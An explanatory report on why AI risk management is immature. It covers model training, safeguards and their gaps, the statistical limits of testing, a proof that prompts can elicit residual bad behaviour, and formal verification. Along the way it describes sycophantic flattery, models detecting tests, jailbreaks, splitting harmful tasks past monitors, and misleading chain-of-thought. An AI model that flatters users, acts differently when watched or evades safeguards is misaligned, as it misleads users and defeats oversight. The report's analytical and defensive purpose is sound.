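# Why AI risk management is still immature: unpredictability, weak safeguards and the pace of change

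## What managing the risks of AI involves, and what a mature version would have

AI risk management means identifying, analysing, reducing and governing the risks that AI systems pose, and repeating that work for as long as a system is in use. Engineers and regulators practised risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power long before anyone applied it to general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task. Companies began publishing safety plans for their most capable models only in 2023, and the European Union's AI Act, one of the first laws to set safety duties for such models, entered into force in 2024.

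The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the broadest review of the evidence. Governments asked for the series at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and the first edition appeared in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to this second edition. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated members of an advisory panel, which gave technical feedback, but the writers had full discretion over the text. China nominated a member, but the United States, where most of the world's notable models come from, did not. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed drafts. The writers were asked to bring the evidence together for policymakers, and they make no policy recommendations.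 They drew on work published before December 2025, so the report does not cover the events of 2026.

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister of electronics and information technology, wrote in a foreword that the world's risk management frameworks are "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps". This is a minister's judgment, not a scientific finding. In the body of the text, Bengio and colleagues call AI risk management "nascent" and use "immature and fragmented" only for research into measuring models' abilities and effects. To test either description, we first need to know how developers make a model and what they can do to control it.

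### How developers make a general-purpose model

A large language model, the most familiar kind of general-purpose model, is a neural network made up of layers of simple calculating units with connections of differing strength between them. Each strength is an adjustable number called a weight, and a leading model has billions or trillions of weights. Developers set up a training procedure that finds the weights, rather than writing them by hand.

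Developers start with a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet, which staff and software clean and sort. In pre-training, the model takes in a passage and predicts the next word. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real next word and adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the real word more likely. This happens over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is called a base model. Because knowledge of a subject helps to predict text about it, the model picks up grammar, history, programming and some virology without anyone having listed what it should know.

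A base model continues text. It does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous ones, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers. People also rate its answers, and developers adjust the weights to make the kinds of answer rated highly more likely. This method is called "reinforcement learning from human feedback". In mathematics and programming, where software can check whether an answer is right, that check can replace the human rating. Developers alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. Then they combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web search and filters, and release the result as a product.

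When a trained model misbehaves, an engineer cannot find and rewrite a faulty line, as they could in an ordinary program. What the model has learned is spread across a great many units, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. To change the behaviour, a developer trains the model again, then tests whether the change took hold and whether it disturbed anything else.

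The training target is also only a stand-in for what the developer wants. Predicting the next word and pleasing the person who rates the answer are both different from giving accurate help. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the second difference with a user who asks a model's opinion of a haiku whose last line has one syllable too many. The model calls the poem lovely and does not mention the fault. Such flattery is harmless when it concerns a poem, but it matters much more when the user is asking about a medicine.

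### The four parts of risk management

Risk management standards use different terms, but most divide the work into identification, analysis and evaluation, mitigation, and governance. The concern that a chatbot might help a novice make a biological weapon illustrates how these parts fit together.

Identification means finding and describing what could go wrong. A developer might use threat modelling to map how a harm could come about: who might attempt an attack, what knowledge and materials they would need, and at which step a model could supply something they lack. Meta and Anthropic say they use this method. Developers also consult outside specialists and pay "bug bounties" to people who report weaknesses.

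The next task is to judge how large the risk is and compare it with some standard of acceptable risk. Developers rely on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave, and on red-teaming, in which people or programs act as adversaries to find weaknesses. In 2025 several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help towards such a weapon. The tests did not show that the models would help, or how likely that was. Even tests that found no problem would not have ruled one out, since a red team with little time or restricted access can miss a weakness.

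Mitigation involves reducing a risk and deciding how much of it to accept. The companies in question released their models with additional safeguards. Some developers make if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure, such as tighter security or real-time monitoring, if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. These commitments form the core of the frontier safety frameworks, the companies' published plans for severe risks. Developers still largely decide for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for validating that decision before release.

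Governance determines who can stop a release, who must publish what, and who must be told about an accident. In the biological case, one part of governance is the "system card", a document in which the developer describes how it trained and tested the model. Some governance rules are now law, such as the requirements in California's Senate Bill 53 for openness about safety frameworks and for incident reporting.

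The four parts form a cycle. A company should use what it learns from a deployed model to update its list of hazards, its tests and its safeguards for the next one. It can only do this if somebody collects the information.

### Safeguards along a model's life

A safeguard is any technical measure meant to prevent harmful behaviour or misuse, inside the model or around it. The main types appear below in the order a developer usually applies them. The descriptions of these safeguards and their weaknesses come from Bengio and colleagues.

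| Safeguard | When it acts | How it works | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before and during training | Developers remove material that could teach dangerous skills, such as certain virology papers | Costly and error-prone on huge collections; works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours |
| Safety training | After pre-training | Human ratings favour harmless answers; "adversarial training" exposes the model to attacks and trains it to resist them | Developers need examples of an attack to train against it; refusals can fail in languages that are rare in the training data |
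| Input and output filters | While the product runs | Separate software blocks harmful requests and harmful answers | Needs extra computing power; some attacks get past |
| Monitoring | While the product runs and afterwards | Software or staff look for signs of misuse, or read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers (chain-of-thought monitoring) | Users can split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts; the written reasoning can mislead |
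| Access limits | From release onwards | The developer keeps the model on its own servers, releases it in stages, vets users and closes accounts | No hold over people who have downloaded the model |

Data filtering and safety training shape the model itself. The other three safeguards are applied around it, and they work only while the developer, or a company acting for it, runs the model. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, so its users can leave out the filters and monitoring, and they can undo the safety training with further training. The developer also cannot recall the copies. Data filtering holds up better because the model never acquired the filtered knowledge, though a determined user may try to teach it.

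Agents, which pursue a task over many steps and use tools such as a browser or a code terminal, need different restraints. A developer can put an agent in a "sandbox", a closed environment from which it cannot post to the internet or change important files, but an agent whose job is to act on the outside world cannot do that job from inside one. A developer can also require a person to approve the agent's actions, but people who approve a machine's decisions all day tend to trust it too much.

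Since every safeguard has gaps, developers combine several, a practice known as defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues compare it with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, each of which stops some infections that the others miss. The benefit depends on the layers failing for different reasons. Suppose three layers each miss one attack in ten. If their failures are independent, one attack in a thousand gets through all three, but if all three miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through, as it would with a single layer. The number of layers in a system therefore does not show how safe it is.

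### Four groups of obstacles

Bengio and colleagues describe ten difficulties in managing these risks and sort them into four groups.

The first problem is gaps in scientific understanding. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, researchers cannot reliably explain its outputs, and tests before release are a poor guide to how it will behave in use. In one study in their review, language models that researchers had trained further to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

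Developers also have information that outsiders lack. They know what data they used, what went wrong during training and how the model did in internal tests, and they keep much of this private. Some of their reasons are legitimate, such as protecting trade secrets or security. Outsiders can seldom repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies also have internal models that are more capable than anything they offer the public, so independent researchers may be studying outdated systems.

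The third group, market failures, concerns incentives. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a rival that does not. Too little testing can also harm people who never bought the product. If someone puts a woman's face into a fake intimate image, the harm to her does not appear in the developer's accounts. She may also struggle to win compensation in court, because responsibility is spread over the company that trained the model, the company that built an application on it, and the person who used it.

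The last group of limits is institutional. Major laws take years to write, while the best models improve from month to month. Lawmakers also face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, in which early rules may be ineffective but waiting for proof may let harm happen. A few models underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can spread to all of them at once. Countries could coordinate their rules, but that takes long negotiations and limits each country's freedom to set its own.

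These obstacles need different remedies. A legislature could order companies to disclose their test results, but it could not order them to run a test that predicts behaviour well if nobody knows how to build one. Better science would not make a company share what it knew or hold back a product.

### A yardstick of maturity

Whether AI risk management is immature depends on what counts as mature. The five questions below are this report's own test of maturity. They are based on general risk-management practice, but no standards body has issued them in this form.

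1. **Are the hazards known?** A mature field has a tested list of the ways its systems cause harm, and new entries have become rare. General-purpose AI makes this hard, because users keep finding new things to do with it.
2. **Can anyone put a number on the risk?** The number may be rough, but it should say how likely a harm is and how severe, with an honest margin of error. In mature safety-critical industries systems often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. Computer scientists cannot yet give robust assurances of that kind that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.
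3. **Has anyone measured what the controls achieve?** It is not enough that a filter exists. Someone must know how much harm it prevents in real use, against people who are trying to get round it.
4. **Does someone independent check?** The checker needs access to the system and the evidence, and must be free to publish an unwelcome answer. Companies' safety frameworks do not yet have standardised external audits.
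5. **Do incidents lead to changes?** People report accidents and near misses, somebody investigates them, and other companies alter their designs or procedures as a result.

The answers are matters of degree, and a field can do well on one question and badly on another. A mature field can still have accidents. Aviation does, and it counts as mature partly because of how it responds to each one.

At the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he wanted a shared understanding of emerging risks, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Those requests match the questions about hazards,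 independent checks and incidents, and governments can make progress on all three by agreement. Xinhua's account does not mention quantifying the risk or the effect of controls, which also requires methods that researchers have yet to develop.

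## What theory and statistics say about guaranteeing a model's behaviour

A developer can try to guarantee a model's behaviour through training, tests of the finished model, layers of safeguards or mathematical proof. Researchers can state the limits of each method fairly exactly, and some of those limits come from work on aircraft software done decades before the first large language model.

### Two gaps that training leaves

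A model that scores well in training can still behave badly, because the training target captures only part of what the developer wants and good behaviour on the training inputs may not carry over to new ones.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper with 17 authors, describes both gaps. The first, which explains the flattering verdict on the haiku, is that answers can earn high ratings by pleasing people without being correct. Pleasing answers are often correct too, so the difference may hardly matter at first. It matters more as training pushes the score higher, since anything that raters like will earn points. Economists and computer scientists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

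Collecting more ratings does not necessarily help. Dalrymple and colleagues cite results showing that most kinds of data about human preferences fit several underlying goals, even with unlimited data.

The second gap would remain even with a perfect target. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with poisoning someone, and every such request in the training data names a poison. A model that refuses whenever a poison's name appears gets a perfect score, and so does one that refuses whenever its answer would help a poisoner. The developer can't tell from the score which model they have, because the two differ only on requests that the training data did not contain, such as one that gives a chemical formula instead of a name, or one from a nurse who needs an antidote.

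Dalrymple and colleagues note that many machine-learning methods give confident wrong answers in unfamiliar situations. They also expect such situations to be normal, because wide use of powerful AI will change the circumstances in which people use it. The developer therefore has to check how a model behaves, although neither point shows that a particular model will misbehave.

### What a clean test record shows

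Surgeons faced the statistical side of this problem in the 1990s, when keyhole surgery was spreading and some of them reported series of operations without a death. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that a complication not seen in n patients may still happen to the next one. When n is above 30, its probability could be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

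John D. Cook's *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (2010) gives a short derivation. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests, and each test is an independent draw from those requests. One test goes well with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row go well with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably open, set that probability to 5% and solve for p:

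(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a test record with so few failures would occur less than one time in twenty.

A developer who runs 10,000 tests and sees no failure can therefore say, at 95% confidence, that the model fails on no more than about 3 requests in 10,000. If the product handles a billion requests a day, that upper limit is equivalent to 300,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but these tests cannot establish that. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need to run three billion tests without a failure. A single failure among the original 10,000 tests would raise the limit to about 4.7 in 10,000.

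Even this modest result depends on test inputs that resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another because people use it differently. They knew of no way to predict reliability in one environment from test results in another. Results from a test set of mostly short English questions are therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in long conversations in Tamil.

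Conditions of use can also change after a test. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to step in, and infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. Confidence in that inference is low, because a car that failed exactly that often would still complete a million miles without failure 37% of the time. At 95% confidence, the test supports only an upper limit of three failures in a million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the estimate may stop holding if human drivers grow used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. Language models are also harder to test because, as Bengio and colleagues report, they now distinguish tests from real use more often than before.

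The rule of three does not protect against attackers, because it limits how often typical requests fail and attackers do not send typical requests. They search for an input that works and then reuse it. If only one typical request in a trillion triggers a certain failure, ten thousand random tests will almost certainly miss it, but once someone finds that request and posts it online, anyone can use it. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release. Red-team tests are more relevant here because a red team searches as an attacker does, but its attempts are not a random sample, so the rule of three does not apply to them. If a red team finds nothing, how reassuring that is depends on how its skill compares with that of the people who will try later.

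### The older problem of life-critical software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined whether testing could show that a program was safe enough to fly an aircraft. They used the kind of requirement that applies to critical aircraft systems, which allows a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A program that just meets it fails on average once in ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would expect to wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years, and one failure is too few for a sound estimate.

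Finding and fixing faults does not shorten the testing time enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs. But each remaining fault causes failures more rarely than the one before, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

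Littlewood and Strigini came to the same conclusion by a different calculation. On their analysis, if an observer knows only that a program has run for some period without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for the same period again before its first failure. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion failure-free hours first. They also showed that testing brings diminishing returns in practice. During the testing of a command and control system, the time spent on tests grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

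Littlewood and Strigini also point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, so the repaired program has to run for a long time before anyone can trust it as much as the old one. A developer who retrains a language model after a failure is in a similar position, because retraining can change behaviour that earlier tests had checked. They also asked how far a good record with earlier products supports trust in the next one. If a method has succeeded in all n attempts, and the observer started with no other information, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe releases that is 6/7, which leaves a one-in-seven chance that the sixth will not be safe. The formula treats each release as an independent trial of the same kind, which is optimistic when each new model can do things that the last one could not.

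Complex software can still be reliable despite these results, but it is hard to know that before years of use have shown it. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected the common reading that their earlier paper had set a numerical ceiling on what testing can establish. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence testers can collect. They wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, which shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment and the program that marks the answers could be trusted.

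The same shift helps developers of language models. They can send a model millions of requests, and three million without a failure would lower the upper bound on its failure rate to one in a million. This works where software can mark the answers. If a virologist has to judge whether an answer would help someone grow a pathogen, the virologist's time limits the number of tests far more than computing does.

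### The arithmetic of layers

Defence in depth seems to avoid the need for these enormous tests. A few hundred attacks are enough to show that a layer misses about 10% of them. If three such layers fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks get through all three, as in the earlier example, and testers don't have to measure that rate directly.

Layers may also share only some of their weaknesses. Suppose one weakness, such as an unusual way of encoding text, defeats all three layers on 2% of attempts. If the layers fail independently on the other 98%, they let through about another 0.1% at most. The total is then about 2%, some twenty times the figure that multiplication gave. A fourth layer with the same weakness would do little to reduce that total.

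| How the layers fail (each misses about 10%) | Attacks that pass three layers | Attacks that pass four |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Independently, apart from a shared weakness on 2% of attempts | About 2% | About 2% |
| Always on the same attacks | 10% | 10% |

Software engineers tested this idea long ago. Hoping to avoid shared faults, they had separate teams write versions of a program and let the versions vote on each answer. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known experiment, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson could reject independence at 99% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason versions fail together even when the teams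 never speak to each other. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, and the next version is more likely to fail on it too. Littlewood and Strigini found that using different versions does improve reliability, but by much less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

AI safeguards can easily share weaknesses. A developer may build an input filter from a language model much like the one it protects, trained on similar text, so a request in a rare language may confuse both. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several different models to detect malicious inputs. Two detectors that each fail once in n times would fail together once in n² times, but only if they fail independently.

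For very reliable systems, Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot determine whether this condition holds. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A tester could run the system for a century, probably see no joint failure, and conclude that the versions were independent. The tester would then overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300. A joint failure rate of 2% is much easier to detect. A few hundred attacks sent through all the layers at once should reveal it, provided they include the kind that exploits the weakness. The developer has to test the whole stack, because separate scores for each layer cannot show how often the layers fail together.

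Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. With 300 attempts, that chance rises to 95%, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. If better safeguards cut the chance per attempt to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 3,000 attempts to reach 95%, and software can send that many requests quickly.

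Real attempts are rarely independent. Repeating a request that the model always refuses gains nothing, but someone who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than the formula predicts. A developer who closes an account after a few suspicious requests lowers the chance of success, and this may help more than a slightly better filter.

### A formal limit on alignment by training

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether training can completely eliminate a behaviour. "Alignment" here means the training and instructions that make a model behave as people want. They proved that, under certain assumptions, if a model retains any tendency towards a bad behaviour, some prompt will trigger it.

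One way to analyse a language model is to treat it as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved. Before anyone types a prompt, the ill-behaved source has a small weight, α, and the well-behaved source has the rest. The model continues whatever text it receives, so a prompt changes these weights. A prompt that resembles the ill-behaved source's text increases that source's weight.

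How quickly this happens depends on how distinct the two sources are, which Wolf and colleagues measure with a number β. On average, each sentence taken from the ill-behaved source multiplies the odds in that source's favour by at least e^β. If α is one in a hundred million and β is 5, both at the mild end of the ranges they estimated, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148. The odds are still about 30 to 1 against the ill-behaved source after three sentences, but nearly 5 to 1 in its favour after four.

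The theorem gives the length of prompt, in sentences, that is enough:

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

Here ε sets how close the model's average behaviour must come to that of the ill-behaved source. Because α appears inside a logarithm, training has to reduce it by a very large factor to make much difference. If α were a thousand times smaller, the attacker in the example would need only one or two more sentences.

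Other defences force the attacker to write a longer prompt but do not prevent the attack. If the developer puts instructions about good behaviour before every conversation, the attack must grow in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the text it continues, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them. The developer can also generate several answers and keep the best-behaved one, but the length of the attack needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers.

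Wolf and colleagues tried the method on Llama 2 13B chat, a Meta model trained using human ratings. They could not extract an ill-behaved source from it, so they trained a second copy to behave badly and used sentences from that copy as prompts. The original model shifted towards the bad behaviour after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. An instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. Their main test concerned statements about agreeableness and a second concerned hostility to immigration, so the experiment does not measure how easily the method would extract help with a weapon.

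The theorem applies only if the ill-behaved source stays ill-behaved whatever the prompt and remains distinguishable from the other source however long the text becomes. Real models may not divide so neatly, and Wolf and colleagues leave that question open. The theorem also assumes that the model's weights are fixed and that an attacker can influence it only through prompts. It does not cover filters, account checks or methods that alter the model's internal activity while it runs. Limiting prompt length could in theory block the attack. The attack would also fail to elicit a behaviour that training had removed completely, which is one argument for filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

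Wolf and colleagues also suggest, without claiming to have proved it, that training with human ratings might make bad behaviour rarer but, by separating it more sharply from good behaviour, easier to trigger on purpose. In their experiments, β, which measures this separation, was about five times larger in the model trained with human ratings than in the base model.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the most that training can improve a measure of answer quality for a given amount of drift from the base model. In the paper's experiments on safety and summarisation, generating several answers and keeping the best came close to this limit. But this is one of the methods that Wolf and colleagues showed an attacker could defeat, so a method can be nearly optimal on average without being secure.

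Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that, under strict definitions, a system cannot be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. They count a system as safe only if it never makes a false claim, and as generally intelligent only if it always matches or exceeds human capability. One false claim in a trillion answers would therefore make a system unsafe, and the proof does not show whether developers could reach an error rate that people would accept.

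The theory of computation shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, but engineers can still prove things about programs they have designed with proof in mind. Some people argue from this result that nobody could show a superintelligent system to be safe, because such a system might be able to run any program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, England, gives the standard answer, which is that particular programs can still be predictable. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable.

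### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to build AI systems in that way. They compare the present state of AI with bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within the decade. Civil engineers later gained a deeper theory of structures, and failures fell below 0.4% per decade. The proposed counterpart for AI, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

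- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and how uncertain that description is.
- **A safety specification** states in formal terms which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, or a sound upper limit on the probability of harm, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

One of their examples is translating a program from C into Rust, which makes some common security faults harder to write. A language model writes the translation. The world model describes which inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security fault. The verifier checks a proof that the translation meets these conditions. Nobody needs to understand or trust the language model, because a bad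 translation will not pass. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but checking one takes only a few hundred lines of code, which people can inspect.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would give. The verifier's scale runs from 0 to 10, with unsystematic testing at level 1 and automated red-teaming at level 4. At level 8, the verifier can quantify how much of the space of possible inputs it has not yet covered, which they regard as the minimum for a strong guarantee. At level 9, it gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and at level 10 a person can also read and check the proof.

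Most of the criticism concerns the world model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the real world. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson makes a similar objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), using examples such as the software that helped to land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Formal verification showed that this software was free of certain internal faults, but it did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the lander's computer. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

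Living things are harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating the human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells.

A reader's comment on Dickson's post argues that he attacks a more ambitious claim than the one Dalrymple and colleagues make. One of their near-term examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. Engineers would need to specify the forbidden sequences and prove that the machine rejects them, without having to simulate a human body. This answers the objection for dangers that someone has already identified, but not for harmful sequences that nobody has thought to forbid. Those sequences matter more when an AI system can design new ones.

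Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the world model will contain errors and propose to account for them in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is proved safe under the model will stay safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability that a thousand-step plan stays safe is only 37%. The actual risk may be much lower, but a guarantee for an agent that takes many steps needs an extremely accurate model.

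They also argue that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that with their method these are at least written down where others can examine them. That is an advantage over a test score with no stated conditions. They further claim that if an AI system can reliably carry out dangerous plans, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This claim is weaker, because the model might exist only inside the system's weights, in a form that no person could audit.

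The specification raises the same problem as the first gap in training. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead require that the system never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to find out what the system believes.

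### How far verification and interpretability have come

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, might eventually let researchers read a system's beliefs. It might also let them break a model's internal activity into parts with known functions, estimate how often each part fails, and calculate a limit on how often the whole model fails, as engineers do for other machines. Testers could search for failures by watching the model's internal states as well as its answers. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe attempts to extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which engineers could then verify.

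These were still hopes for the largest models at the end of 2025 because, as Bengio and colleagues found, researchers could not yet reliably explain such a model's outputs.

Formal verification has a longer record of success, but on much narrower problems. Dalrymple and colleagues list proofs that a robot will avoid collisions with a stated probability, that a drone's controller will keep it within a safe region, and that medical device software has certain properties. They also cite automatic translation of simple programs with a proof that the result is equivalent to the original. They say such proofs take a lot of specialist labour, even for simple properties of ordinary software, and hope that AI systems trained only on mathematics and computer science can do much of this work. That would make it practical to check more of the code that models write, but people would still have to supply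 the specification and the world model.

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that this description may be wrong. The proof may also contain a mistake. In 2011 they wrote that the tools had improved, but that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

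## How well AI capabilities have been predicted

Developers can test for a dangerous ability, or forbid it in a specification, only if someone expects it to appear. Researchers can predict a new model's average error on text quite accurately before training it, but they have been much less successful at predicting what the model will be able to do.

### Training loss and emergent abilities

Training loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave the real next word a probability p, the loss on that word is −ln(p), which is zero when p is 1 and about 0.69 when p is one half. *Emergence* (2025) recounts the finding that average loss falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as models and their training data grow. The curve is a power law, so each tenfold increase in data removes about the same proportion of the loss that training can still reduce. A developer can therefore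 train a few small models, fit the curve to their results and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it does not show which tasks the model can do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and listed 137 examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and some kinds of translation as typical cases. Small models scored no better than chance on such tasks, but scores rose steeply above a certain size, so extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted the rise.

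Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten words long and earns credit only if every word is right. If the model gets each word right with probability p, independently of the others, the answer earns credit with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each word right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
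| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

The values in the left-hand column can rise steadily for years while those in the right-hand column stay near zero and then rise sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that many claimed jumps disappeared when they used a smoother measure or better statistics.

Based on this explanation, forecasters can measure how well small models perform single steps and calculate when whole tasks will become feasible. The safety problem remains because a computer virus works only if every step does, so the ability to make a working one still arrives quickly. Forecasters must also have thought of the task in advance and found a smooth measure for it.

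Whether these abilities appear suddenly is still disputed, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026). A 2025 paper is titled *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, where "downstream" means the tasks people actually want done. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points to a weakness in the definition of emergence. A developer who trained only large models could not say which abilities had emerged, because there would be no small models to compare them with.

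### How long benchmarks last

Benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, show that models have improved quickly on tasks researchers thought were hard. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) finds that models are nearing maximum scores within months on mathematics, science and coding tests that were meant to challenge them for years.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. About 14 months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, though on a smaller set from which Epoch had removed errors. Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation that people can solve. The best score was 0.5% in March 2026 and 62.7% in early September, both with the same standard software around the model.

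That software supplies a model's tools and manages the information in its context. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with different software that used features designed by OpenAI. Benaich cites a controlled study in which better tools, context and feedback raised another model's success on 100 coding tasks from 52.5% to 65.5% without any change to its weights. Someone forecasting from training alone would have missed both gains, and a developer who tests a model with poor tools may underestimate what users will be able to do with it.

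### METR's time horizon

When models score near the maximum on a benchmark, researchers replace it with a harder one, and scores on the two cannot be compared. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, avoids this problem by measuring a task's difficulty as the time a skilled human takes to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate.

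METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR assembles more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of them as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the remaining tasks it relies on estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

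P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent with that horizon has an even chance of success on average across such tasks, but its chances vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so the horizon describes work that a newly hired freelancer could do in that time. Someone who knew the project might do it much faster.

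Progress on this measure has been very fast. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of about four minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

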